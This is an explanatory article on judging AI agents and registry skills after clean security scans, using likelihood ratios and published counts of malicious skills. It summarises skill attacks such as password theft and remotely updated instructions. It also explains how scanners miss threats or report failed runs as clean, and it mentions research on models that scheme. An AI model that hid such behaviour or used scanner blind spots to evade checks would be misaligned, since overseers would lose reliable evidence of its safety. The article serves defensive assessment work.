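# How much a clean automated scan should raise confidence that an AI agent is safe

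## What a clean scan is and when finding nothing counts as evidence

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or a mail account. Companies and software registries check agents and their add-ons with automated scans, which read an agent's files or run the agent and report anything that looks dangerous. A clean scan is one that ran and reported nothing. It is usually some evidence that the agent is safe, and the strength of that evidence depends mostly on how often the scan reports nothing when there is a problem.

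A hypothetical company is about to give its programmers a coding agent that can read the company's code, edit files and run commands. The company has added one skill from a public registry. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. This one teaches the agent to prepare software releases. A security engineer runs one scanner on the agent's code, another on its tool settings and three more on the skill. All five report no findings, and a manager asks whether the agent is safe to deploy.

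Scanner makers answer that question cautiously. In the documentation for *Skill Scanner*, its open-source scanner for skills, Cisco writes "No findings ≠ no risk" and explains that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe, only that the scanner detected no known threat patterns. Everyday usage is looser, even in Cisco's own sample code, which tests a property named "is_safe". In the workflow on ClawHub's *Cisco AI Skill Scanner* page, a result of "SAFE (0 findings)" is the signal to publish, although a note further down repeats the warning. The warning is correct, but the manager can't use it to tell a good clean scan from a worthless one.

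### The parts of an agent and the scans that look at them

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools the model can use, and the environment in which it runs. The agent's behaviour depends on all four, so a careless configuration can undo the model's good training. The harness includes both prompts, which are standing instructions in ordinary language, and framework code, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails around the model. Scanners treat prompts and framework code differently.

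A skill spans these components. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied 67,453 skills from the ClawHub registry. Each consists of a document of instructions, optionally with helper scripts, reference material and declarations of what the skill can do. When a skill's description seems useful for the task, the agent loads the full text into the model's context. Once installed, the skill is in effect part of the agent's program, and most of that program is prose.

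| Part of the agent | What can be wrong with it | Checks that look there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Harmful or unreliable behaviour | Test runs of the model or the whole agent |
| Prompts | Missing or conflicting limits | Review of the text; test runs |
| Framework code | Untrusted text that reaches a dangerous operation | Static analysis of the code |
| Tools and their settings | Excessive access, exposed passwords, misleading tool descriptions | Configuration checks; inspection of the descriptions |
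| Skills | Hidden instructions, malicious scripts, undisclosed behaviour | Pattern rules, malware lookup, review by a language model; test runs |

Most of these are static checks, which read code or instructions without running them. *Agent Audit* (2026) presents one for agents written in Python. The check looks for places where text from a user or the model can reach an operation such as code execution. It also reads the settings for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. A separate command connects to a running server and checks its tool descriptions for planted instructions, without running the tools.

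Pattern rules have trouble judging whether a skill's behavior fits its purpose. A settings file often holds passwords, and a skill that manages configuration has good reason to read it, but an unrelated utility does not. A scanner that checks only for the file access has to flag both skills or neither. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) uses the settings file example to explain why its scanner has a language model read the skill package, decode obscured passages and compare what the scripts do with the skill's intended purpose.

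A dynamic check runs the agent or its code and observes what happens. Koc and colleagues consider a test run in a sandbox (an isolated environment where a skill can do no damage) the most accurate signal of a skill's risk, but say it takes too many resources to run easily on a whole registry. Of the three scanner families in their data, malware lookup misses excessive authority, pattern analysis misses purpose, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that analyses a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, misses runtime behaviour and any bundled code it has not seen. The invented company ran five static checks, but nobody tested the model or watched the agent use the skill.

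A missing result is also different from a clean one. To measure agreement between scanners, Koc and colleagues grouped clean, stale, failed and absent results as "non-positive". That is sensible for counting alarms, but an assessor who did the same would treat failed or missing scans as reassurance. In the study's dataset, 1,580 skills had no result from VirusTotal, the malware-lookup service.

### How a clean result changes the odds

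The strength of a clean scan as evidence depends on the scan's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the scan flags, and the miss rate is 1 minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of sound items that the scan leaves unflagged. The assessor also needs a starting probability, which is the probability of a problem before the scan result is known.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of a problem after a clean scan:

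P(problem, given clean) = P(clean, given problem) × P(problem) ÷ P(clean)

The same rule gives the probability that there is no problem:

P(no problem, given clean) = P(clean, given no problem) × P(no problem) ÷ P(clean)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(clean), which is convenient, because few people could put a number on it. On the left this leaves the new odds of a problem, meaning the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there is none. On the right are the old odds, multiplied by P(clean, given problem) ÷ P(clean, given no problem). The numerator of that fraction is the miss rate and the denominator is the specificity, so

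**new odds = old odds × miss rate ÷ specificity**

The multiplier is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if there is a problem divided by its probability if there is none. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of a problem unchanged, and a clean scan is more reassuring the closer its ratio is to 0.

Suppose the company's starting probability for the skill is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and it can choose between two invented scanners, Keen and Dull. Keen misses 5% of problems, Dull misses 80%, and both have a specificity of 90%.

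| | Keen | Dull |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean scan | 0.056 | 0.89 |
| Odds of a problem after a clean scan | 1 to 162 | about 1 to 10 |
| Probability of a problem after a clean scan | 0.6% | 9.0% |

Counting the skills gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such skills, 100 have a problem and 900 are sound. Each scanner passes 810 of the sound ones. Keen also passes 5 of the bad ones, so 5 of its 815 clean results are wrong. Dull passes 80 of the bad ones, so 80 of its 890 clean results are wrong. Both scanners display the same words for a clean result, so telling them apart requires measuring their miss rates, as researchers have done for real skill scanners.

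Fewer false alarms would make a clean scan from Dull only slightly stronger evidence. If its specificity rose to 100%, its multiplier would fall only from 0.89 to 0.80, because the likelihood ratio of a clean scan can never be lower than the miss rate. Specificity does matter when it is as low as the miss rate, because a clean scan is then no evidence at all. For example, a scanner that flagged one item in ten at random would miss 90% of problems and pass 90% of sound items, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. A clean scan is evidence of safety only if the miss rate is lower than the specificity, or equivalently, if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%.

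The formula's result is only as reliable as its inputs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's structured argument that its models lack the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against their developers. The reviewers recommended using tools such as likelihood ratios, if time permits, to weigh how strongly a test result supports a claim, rather than only noting whether the model passed. They declined to give point estimates in their main text because the inputs were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. An assessor of a skill scanner can estimate its miss rate better if someone has run it on skills with known problems. Otherwise the miss rate is a judgement, and trying several values is more honest than trusting one.

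### The dispute over absence of evidence

Finding nothing can be evidence that a problem is absent, so the popular slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. Econlib quotes a short proof by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The probability of a problem before the scan is a weighted average of its probability after a finding and its probability after no finding. An average lies between the values averaged, so if a finding would raise the probability, finding nothing must lower it.

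The proof does not establish how far the probability falls, and the slogan has some merit because the fall can be tiny. Philosophers of science often approach the question through the Law of Likelihood, which says that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if the first makes the observation more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. In a standard example, finding a fossil intermediate in form between two living species favours the hypothesis that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one must then count against common ancestry, but fossils form so rarely that it hardly counts at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of finding such a fossil is 1 in 1,000 if the species share an ancestor and 1 in 100,000 if they do not. Finding one then multiplies the odds of common ancestry by 100, while failing to find one multiplies them by about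 0.999.

The same asymmetry applies to tests of AI systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two possible rates of harm, one harmful output per 1,000 trials and one per 2,000. If 520 trials pass without harm, the clean record favours the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.3, because 520 trials would probably produce no harm at either rate. When harm is common enough that the testers should have seen it, the paper finds that a clean record is stronger evidence than a single observed harm would be.

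A clean scan is no evidence of safety if the scanner would have found nothing whether or not the danger was there. In an example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington, someone draws a net through a lake and catches only fish longer than ten inches, because the mesh lets anything shorter slip through. The catch would look the same whether all the fish in the lake were that long or only half of them were, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Cisco's list of analyzers shows how easily this can happen with a scan. The behavioral analyzer reads Python files, and another analyzer reads only shell pipelines. If the danger in the company's skill is a sentence in the instructions, a clean result from either analyzer is no evidence that the skill is safe.

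A more careful defence of the slogan separates having reasons to believe something from having objective evidence for it. On this view, finding nothing is objective evidence only when the probabilities behind it are also objective, not just someone's hunch about how often fossils form. The distinction is useful for scans even if one rejects the slogan. If a scanner's miss rate has been measured on problems like the ones at issue, a clean result can shift the confidence of two assessors who disagree about nearly everything else. When the miss rate is a guess, they may reasonably update by different amounts.

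A related objection comes from logic textbooks, which list the "argument from ignorance", the inference that something is true because nobody has shown otherwise, as a fallacy. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) replied that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) extended the idea to other supposed fallacies, arguing that their strength depends on their content. For example, "ghosts exist, because nobody has disproved them" and "this drug is safe, because nobody has found side effects" have the same form, but the drug argument can be a good one.

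*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) argues that a negative result is good evidence when the test is legitimate, meaning that a toxic drug would have produced toxic effects in it. The paper expresses this through sensitivity and "selectivity", its word for specificity, and its equation for a negative result is another form of the odds formula above. It also shows that, from a starting probability of 50%, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one whenever specificity exceeds sensitivity and the two add up to more than 100%, as is common for clinical and psychological tests. Dull is a scanner of this kind. Starting from 50%, its findings are right 67% of the time and its clean results only 53%. For Keen, the figures are 90% and 95%, so a finding is not always more convincing than a clean result.

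People seem to reason roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character in a dialogue should be. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, a gap of 0.26. Evidence from a reliable source averaged 5.58, against 3.21 for an unreliable one, a gap about nine times as large. The ratings suggest that people naturally consider who did the looking and how well, though they cannot show that the formula is correct, which is a matter for probability theory.

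The same paper borrows a railway example. If the timetable for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle does not list Hatfield, the train does not stop there, because a timetable is supposed to list every stop. This property is called epistemic closure, which means that whatever is true would be in the record. Closure comes in degrees. Suppose a colleague, Smith, has not told the organiser of a staff picnic that he is staying away. He is probably coming if everyone else has replied, but his silence is very weak evidence if nobody has. Cisco describes the coverage of a scanner's rules as "inherently incomplete", and the miss rate measures how incomplete it is for a given kind of problem.

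### What Dijkstra's remark rules out

Software engineers' version of the slogan comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing is a way "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

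Dijkstra's remark rules out certainty from a sample of tests, as long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box. People also use it to dismiss conclusions that it does not rule out. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with few enough possible inputs can be tested on every one, and that even when the inputs are endless, testing settles the ones tried. The blog post *complementary validation* (2008) answers Dijkstra by arguing that although tests cannot make bugs impossible, they can lower a reasonable estimate of the chance of meeting one.

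Dijkstra would have disagreed with that answer. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs, and said that the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly is a convincing proof of its correctness. That claim is about confidence as well as certainty, and it is too strong as a general rule. A clean result from Keen lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to 0.6%, which most people would call significant. Proofs can fail too. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) describes a 2017 theft of $31 million from the blockchain platform Ethereum through a flaw in the implementation of a formally verified protocol.

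The stronger claim has some basis, because testers often have no idea what the miss rate is. A fuzzer is a program that tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. Böhme cites the view of the software researchers Hamlet and Taylor that a fuzzer can run for a year without finding anything and still justify no confidence that the software is free of vulnerabilities. He replies that a tester can estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new from what the fuzzer has found so far, especially from how rare the rarest discoveries were. This estimate covers only flaws that the fuzzer can reach and recognise.

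Dijkstra's objection applies to static scans too, even though they read the program instead of treating it as a black box. He held in *Structured programming* that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text, but a scanner that searches the text for known bad patterns proves nothing about patterns missing from its list. Much of a skill's text is also ordinary prose, and what it does depends on how a model interprets it. No proof of the usual kind is available for that prose, so the company has to rely on probabilities.

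Those probabilities also have to cover the whole agent. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. Suppose the company is 99% confident, based on clean scans and other evidence, that each of the five parts is sound: model, prompts, framework code, tools and skill. If the parts fail independently, the company can be about 95% confident that all five are sound. That figure still omits problems that arise only when sound parts work together.

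## Naming the claim and setting the starting probability

The 99% for each part in that calculation depends on what "sound" means. It could mean that nobody made the part malicious, that the part has no flaw an attacker could exploit, or that it won't lead the agent to do harm in ordinary use. A scan that supports one of these claims may be no evidence for another, so the company has to choose a claim before it can set a starting probability or look up a miss rate.

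### Three claims inside "the agent is safe"

The claim that no component is malicious is about intent. It is false if someone wrote the company's release skill to steal passwords. Malware lookup, pattern rules, a language model's review of the text, and a test run in which the theft could happen all provide evidence about the claim. A clean result may be weaker evidence of good intent than the scanner's record on old samples suggests, because attackers can test their work on a public scanner before they publish it.

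The claim that the code has no exploitable flaw is about whether an outsider could misuse code written in good faith. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk, 2026) describes a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill tells the agent to check the site every few hours and download new instructions. Even if the site's operator is honest, anyone who took over the site could direct every agent that runs the skill. Static analysis of the code and checks of its settings can find weaknesses like this, but a malware lookup mostly can't, because it searches for files already known to be bad.

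In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scored 6,309 skills from two marketplaces separately for intent and for exposure, meaning how much damage a skill's reach could do, whatever its author intended. Every skill judged malicious or suspicious had at least medium exposure, but 1,306 of the 5,971 skills judged benign had high or critical exposure. A skill that passed a perfect scan for malice would therefore still have had about a one-in-five chance of high or critical exposure.

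The claim that the agent rarely takes harmful actions in use can be false even when the other two are true. The company's agent might misread a request and delete the wrong branch of the code, with no attacker involved. Only dynamic checks of the whole agent on tasks like the company's own test this claim directly. A static scan can rule out some causes of harm but can't show how often harm happens. Dynamic checks have gaps too. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half the skills could run shell commands, but when an agent tried nearly all of them in a sandbox, usually once each, shell use appeared in only about one in twelve.

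This claim also needs a number before anyone can test it. "Rarely" might mean fewer than one unauthorised deletion per 10,000 release tasks. The starting probability is then the probability that the agent's true rate is above that limit.

### What the published counts measure

A starting probability usually comes from a base rate, which is the share of similar items that have the problem. Several are available for skills. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) covers every skill then on ClawHub and reports 341 malicious ones. Snyk's researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills in a similar collection. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one weakness in about 26% of skills from two other marketplaces. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues searched the same marketplaces for skills they could confirm were malicious (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026).

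| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Two marketplaces, December 2025 | Any weakness, according to a scanner | 8,126 of 31,132 (26.1%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | The same two, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour seen in a test run and confirmed by two researchers | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Malicious skills, each checked by a researcher | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
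| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, up to 3 February 2026 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | Two marketplaces, July and August 2026 | Malicious, according to a model's score | 206 of 6,309 (3.3%) |

The top two rows differ by a factor of about 160, although they cover the same marketplaces a month apart. Most of that gap comes from differences in definition and standard of proof. Liu, Wang and colleagues use "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, and say their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. In a sample they sorted by hand, the most common pattern was not specifying exact versions of the outside software a skill relies on. The patterns they consider strong signs of malice appeared in 5.2% of skills.

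Liu, Chen and colleagues used a much stricter standard. They used static patterns to pick out 4,287 candidates, then ran them in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and the two researchers agreed that 157 were malicious. They call 157 a lower bound. Each run stopped after 60 seconds, and 93% of the 413 unconfirmed candidates they reviewed contained triggers that had not fired in that time.

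Koi's share is six times Snyk's, although both examined the same registry at about the same time. The main reason seems to be that Koi's researcher validated every finding, while Snyk's team did not have time to review everything its scanners flagged. Those scanners reported at least one critical issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%, so the unreviewed findings are numerous enough to account for Koi's higher figure.

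Secondhand versions of such numbers can be badly wrong. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites a Snyk blog post with "1467 Malicious Payloads" in its title. In Snyk's technical report, 1,467 is the number of skills with at least one issue below the critical level, such as access to a payment system. The report lists 76 skills as confirmed malicious.

A single attacker can also change a count substantially. Koi attributes 335 of its 341 malicious skills to one campaign, and without them the share would be about 0.2%. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. A rate like Koi's therefore mostly reflects one campaign rather than a stable property of skills, and it can fall quickly when a registry removes that campaign. By 16 February, Koi had found 824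 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700, so the share had dropped to about 7.7%. On 31 May, according to Koc and colleagues, ClawHub's automated review rated 0.3% of skills malicious and 37.8% suspicious. Some of the drop to 0.3% is due to the change in review method, because ClawHub's review relied partly on scanners that seldom flag the same skills.

The starting probability also depends on which skills were sampled. Pandey and colleagues deliberately left out the most and least popular skills, and warn against reading their results as rates for a whole marketplace. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat contained openly offered hacking tools, which a company that employs security testers might not call malicious. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, attributes a figure of about 17% to the security company Bitdefender, but that figure covers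 only skills that Bitdefender analysed in the first few weeks after the OpenClaw agent platform's release.

### Correcting a count that came from a scanner

A scanner's count includes false alarms and leaves out what the scanner missed. Both errors can be corrected if someone has measured the scanner's sensitivity and its precision, which is the share of flagged items that really have the problem. Multiplying the flagged share by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by sensitivity restores the misses:

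**true share = flagged share × precision ÷ sensitivity**

Liu, Wang and colleagues checked their scanner against 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. After weighting the sample to match the full collection, they measured a precision of 84.5% and a sensitivity of 83.8%. The corrected share is 26.1% × 0.845 ÷ 0.838, or 26.3%, which is almost unchanged because the two errors nearly cancel. The paper gives a range of 23% to 30% to allow for a language model that sometimes changed its verdict when run again. The labels are also uncertain, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 34 of the 200 skills.

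Without those measurements, the share of skills a scanner flags can't be converted into a base rate. The scanner in *SkillsMetric* (2026) flagged 1.75% of 138,133 skills, but the highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools. It also read only the instruction documents, not the scripts. In *MalSkills* (2026), the scanner flagged 620 skills in a collection of about 150,000, and human reviewers confirmed that 400 of them were malicious. At least 0.27% of the collection was therefore malicious, and the true share depends on how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

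Of those 400 skills, 262 were in registries that already had some kind of security check. This matters because the company's skill also comes from a registry. If a base rate describes skills that remained listed after a registry's scan, it already reflects that scan, so the company can't use the registry's clean result to lower the probability again.

### How context changes the share judged malicious

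Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many findings were false alarms caused by reading skills without the surrounding project that might explain what they do. From March 2026 data, they randomly sampled 3,000 pairings of a skill with its code repository, using only skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had rated as high risk. They copied the repository successfully for 2,887 pairings, and a language model then compared each skill with the surrounding documentation and code. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairings, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

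That result is good evidence that the scanners raised many false alarms, but 0.52% is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it is not a base rate for malicious skills. It also leaves out ClawHub, whose skills had no repository to compare. The test counted a pairing as suspicious only if the repository looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in a respectable-looking project would have passed. Two researchers checked 20 of the repositories by hand and judged all 18 that were still available to be benign. With a sample that small, we can be 95% confident only that the share of bad repositories is below about 15%.

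The repository gives the company a reason to adjust the starting probability. A release skill that sits in an established project and does what the project's documentation describes should get a lower starting probability than one from a new account that has published nothing else. The adjustment should be modest, because someone else can take over a project. The same study found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names an attacker could have re-registered.

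Popularity is a poorer guide. Pandey and colleagues found no trend in threats across three popularity bands on one marketplace and only a weak decline on the other. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that attackers can inflate download counts.

### One clean scan from three starting points

Suppose a clean scan has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for the claim in question, so it divides the odds of a problem by ten. How much this changes the probability of a problem depends on the assessor's starting probability.

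| Starting probability | Starting odds | Odds after a clean scan | Probability after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1 to 9,990 | 0.01% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 1 to 190 | 0.52% |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 3 to 70 | 4.1% |

If the company will accept a 1% chance of a problem, the scan changes the decision only in the middle row. At a starting probability of 0.1%, the skill was acceptable before the scan, and at 30% it is still unacceptable afterwards. A clean scan would need a likelihood ratio of about 0.024 or lower to bring 30% down to 1%.

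The three starting probabilities are realistic, but for different claims. For malice, the counts above run from about 0.2% to 12%, so the 10% assumed earlier for the company's skill is near the top of the range. If we take 3% as a central figure, a clean scan lowers the probability of malice to 0.3%, and the full range becomes 0.02% to 1.3%. The 30% row is closer to the share of skills with any weakness. That share is only a rough guide to exploitable flaws, because nobody had to show that an attacker could use the weaknesses. We would also need to measure the likelihood ratio again for exploitable flaws, since a scanner that catches nine in ten skills that steal passwords may miss most careless code.

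The starting probability is higher still for a broader claim, such as that a skill needs human review. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two people review 180 skills from ClawHub and mark those with a definite concern that warranted human review, malicious or not. The sample came from a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to the scanned version. Among skills in the pool that none of ClawHub's three scanners had flagged, they estimate that 24% warranted review. An assessor who used a low rate of malice as the starting probability that a skill needs review would be far too confident that it doesn't.

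### When there is no base rate

Some claims have no base rate to use as a starting probability. An assessor who wants to know whether a new AI model has harmful goals can't look up the share of similar models that had them, because no one knows the answer for a large set of models. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case faced a similar problem when they declined to give point estimates.

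The starting probability should be above zero even if nobody has confirmed a case, because no test result, however alarming, can raise a probability of zero. Ignorance doesn't justify a default of 50% either. Harmful goals come in many kinds, and giving 50% to each of three mutually exclusive goals would add up to 150%.

It is more honest to state a range of starting probabilities and report the likelihood ratio separately. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a harmful goal at 0.1% and another at 20%, and both accept that a clean test has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The clean test then halves the odds, which takes 0.1% to 0.05% and 20% to 11%. A reader with a different starting probability can apply the same ratio. The assessors' odds differ by a factor of about 250 both before and after the test, so a single middle figure would hide almost all of their disagreement.

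The report can also give the highest starting probability at which the clean result would be enough. In odds, this is the acceptable limit divided by the likelihood ratio. With a limit of 1% and a ratio of 0.5, the highest starting probability is about 2%, so the clean result is enough for the first assessor, who was already within the limit, but not for the second. With a ratio of 0.1, it would be about 9%.

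If the likelihood ratio is a guess, it needs a range too. If it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability after a clean test would range from 0.03% to 18%, and with a ratio of 0.9 the clean result would barely change the starting probability.

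## Checking what the scan actually examined

A scanner's measured miss rate can help interpret a new scan only if the scanner worked as well this time as it did during the measurement. If it crashed, skipped the file where the problem would be or had no rule for that problem, its clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not raise confidence that the problem is absent.

Partial failures weaken a clean result without making it worthless. Suppose a scanner reads a share c of the places where a problem could be, all equally likely, and flags a share s of the problems in what it reads. Then

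**miss rate = 1 − c × s**

Keen, the invented scanner that misses 5% of problems, would miss 43% if it read only 60% of a skill. It would also give fewer false alarms, so its specificity would rise from 90% to about 94%. If the starting probability of a problem were 10%, a clean result would lower it to 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if Keen had read the whole skill.

### How a failed analysis can look clean

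A release gate is an automated check that blocks new software if it finds a violation. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes one that passed although one part had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of eight. Nobody had set up one of the databases, so every check that needed it ended in an error. The gate discarded those checks and passed because it found no violations among the rest. The 48-second run looked healthy, but it was fast because much of the work never happened. This went on for about two weeks.

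The repaired gate compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. It also blocks the release if the result is "unable to determine", a third possible outcome. It failed the next build on the same six of eight checks it had been passing. Jeon recommends testing any gate with an input on which every check fails to run, because a rule that only counts violations will pass that input. The paper adds eight similar cases, but Jeon found them while looking for this pattern, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

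A scanner's output format can distinguish a scan that found nothing from one that never ran. *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata01* (2023), an OASIS standard for scanner output, requires an empty list of results when a scan ran and found nothing, and forbids an empty list when the scan failed to start. A dashboard that only counts results would show zero for both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) makes a similar distinction for individual warnings. Its tool dismisses a warning only when an analysis has ruled the error out, and records a timeout as "unresolved".

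Static analyzers tend to fail less noticeably because many of them have to imitate a compiler. According to *Static Analysis Deployment Pitfalls* (2022), small discrepancies can make an analyzer misinterpret source code or skip it entirely. Teams usually notice the many false alarms that result, but not the missed bugs. *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) advises teams to agree on a maximum ratio of errors per line for a run to count.

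### Successful runs with missing analysis

Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, measured how often such problems occur under a "success" status. They collected 20,000 cases from 1,116 open-source projects in C and C++, with 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 fixed cases for each year from 2016 to 2025. Each case is a snapshot of a project, labelled as it stood before or after the repair of a recorded vulnerability. The researchers ran seven configurations of three static analyzers:

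- three releases of CodeQL, which turns a program into a database and runs queries on it
- three releases of Infer, which captures source files as the program compiles and then analyses their functions
- one configuration of Semgrep, which matches patterns in source files, with 170 rules

Semgrep reported success on all 20,000 runs. The study then excluded 256 cases with contradictory labels. Among the remaining 19,744 cases, 15,590 (78.96%) had at least one diagnostic message. The most common problem was a partly parsed file, but in 3,738 cases a rule timed out. In another 109 cases Semgrep scanned no files at all, and the study scored these as clean even though 70 of them were vulnerable.

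An Infer scan scored as a success could have examined even less. The original run captured no source files in 5,347 cases under the 2021 release and 4,120 under the 2026 release, yet all of these were scored as successes. Some had gone through a later recovery step, but the final status did not establish that Infer had analysed the source code. For a 2016 snapshot of Slurm, which schedules jobs on computing clusters, these two releases captured nothing and scored zero. The 2024 release captured the code and reported 298 findings in the scored files, but none was on a line that the repair changed.

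CodeQL's 2026 configuration eventually succeeded on every target, but some successes came from reruns that did less. On two snapshots of BlueZ, the Linux Bluetooth software, two queries were still running when a 12-hour limit expired. The researchers then got a result in about a minute by running fewer queries on a fresh database. While building that database, CodeQL processed 312 of the 464 compilation commands only partly.

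The study also tested whether the number of findings separated vulnerable cases from fixed ones. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable case has more findings than a randomly chosen fixed one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The seven configurations scored between 0.495 and 0.526. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

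| Configuration | Vulnerable cases flagged | Fixed cases flagged | AUROC | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CodeQL 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CodeQL 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Infer 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Infer 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Infer 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
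| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 0.50 | 1.03 |

On this scoring, a clean result was almost no evidence that a case was fixed. Newer CodeQL releases raised F1, a common score that combines precision and sensitivity, from 0.12 to 0.29, but they did so by flagging more cases, both vulnerable and fixed. Semgrep had the highest F1, 0.48, but 63% of its findings came from one rule that matches any call to a common memory function. That rule flagged 3,837 vulnerable cases and 3,932 fixed ones.

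Incomplete parsing can't be the whole explanation, because Semgrep did no better on the 4,045 cases it scanned without any diagnostic. It flagged 31.8% of the vulnerable cases and 32.4% of the fixed ones.

The study's scoring method may explain much of this result. Any qualifying finding in the files changed by a commit counted as a detection, even if it had nothing to do with the vulnerability. A vulnerable snapshot and its repaired version are often nearly identical, so an unrelated warning tends to appear in both and pull AUROC towards 0.5. A finding in a repaired version may also point to a different real flaw. The ratios in the table therefore concern whether one particular vulnerability has been repaired. A clean scan could be better evidence that code isn't full of flaws.

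Tang and colleagues inspected the cases behind the largest drops in performance and found that the scoring was loose. Only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings touched a line that the repair changed. In 11 of 20 Semgrep groups, the study had scored the vulnerable and fixed versions on entirely different files. These are extreme cases, so they can't be used to estimate rates for the whole collection. The counts of diagnostics and empty captures are more reliable because they don't depend on the scoring rule, but they could differ for another language or a scan of whole repositories.

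### Four kinds of coverage

The inspected cases included 14 vulnerable ones in which Semgrep found nothing. In five, the scored files did not match the files the repair changed. In seven, Semgrep scanned the right files but had trouble parsing them or ran out of time on a rule. In the last two, it scanned the right files and reported no diagnostics, but probably missed the mistake because no rule described it. One of these mistakes, in the web cache Varnish, depended on how a pointer related to a length, while the rules the researchers inspected flagged risky function calls.

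Adding a rule does not always help. In the monitoring program Nagios, some functions could receive an empty pointer and try to use it. An extra CodeQL query for empty pointers flagged a simple test example but none of the vulnerable functions, because CodeQL's library assumes by default that pointers are valid and did not track the empty pointer from the calling code into the functions.

A single coverage figure would hide these differences. For an agent, it helps to separate four kinds of coverage:

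- code coverage, the share of the files or lines that a check reached
- rule coverage, the share of the check's rules that ran to completion
- threat coverage, the share of a stated list of threats that the rules address
- behaviour coverage, the share of a stated list of agent behaviours that test runs exercised

Each can be high while another is low, as these invented examples for the company's release skill show.

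| High | Low | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Behaviour | A scanner reads every file, but nobody runs the agent, which skips the approval step when two instructions conflict. |
| Rule | Threat | Every rule finishes, but they all look for known malware, so none would flag an instruction to publish without approval. |
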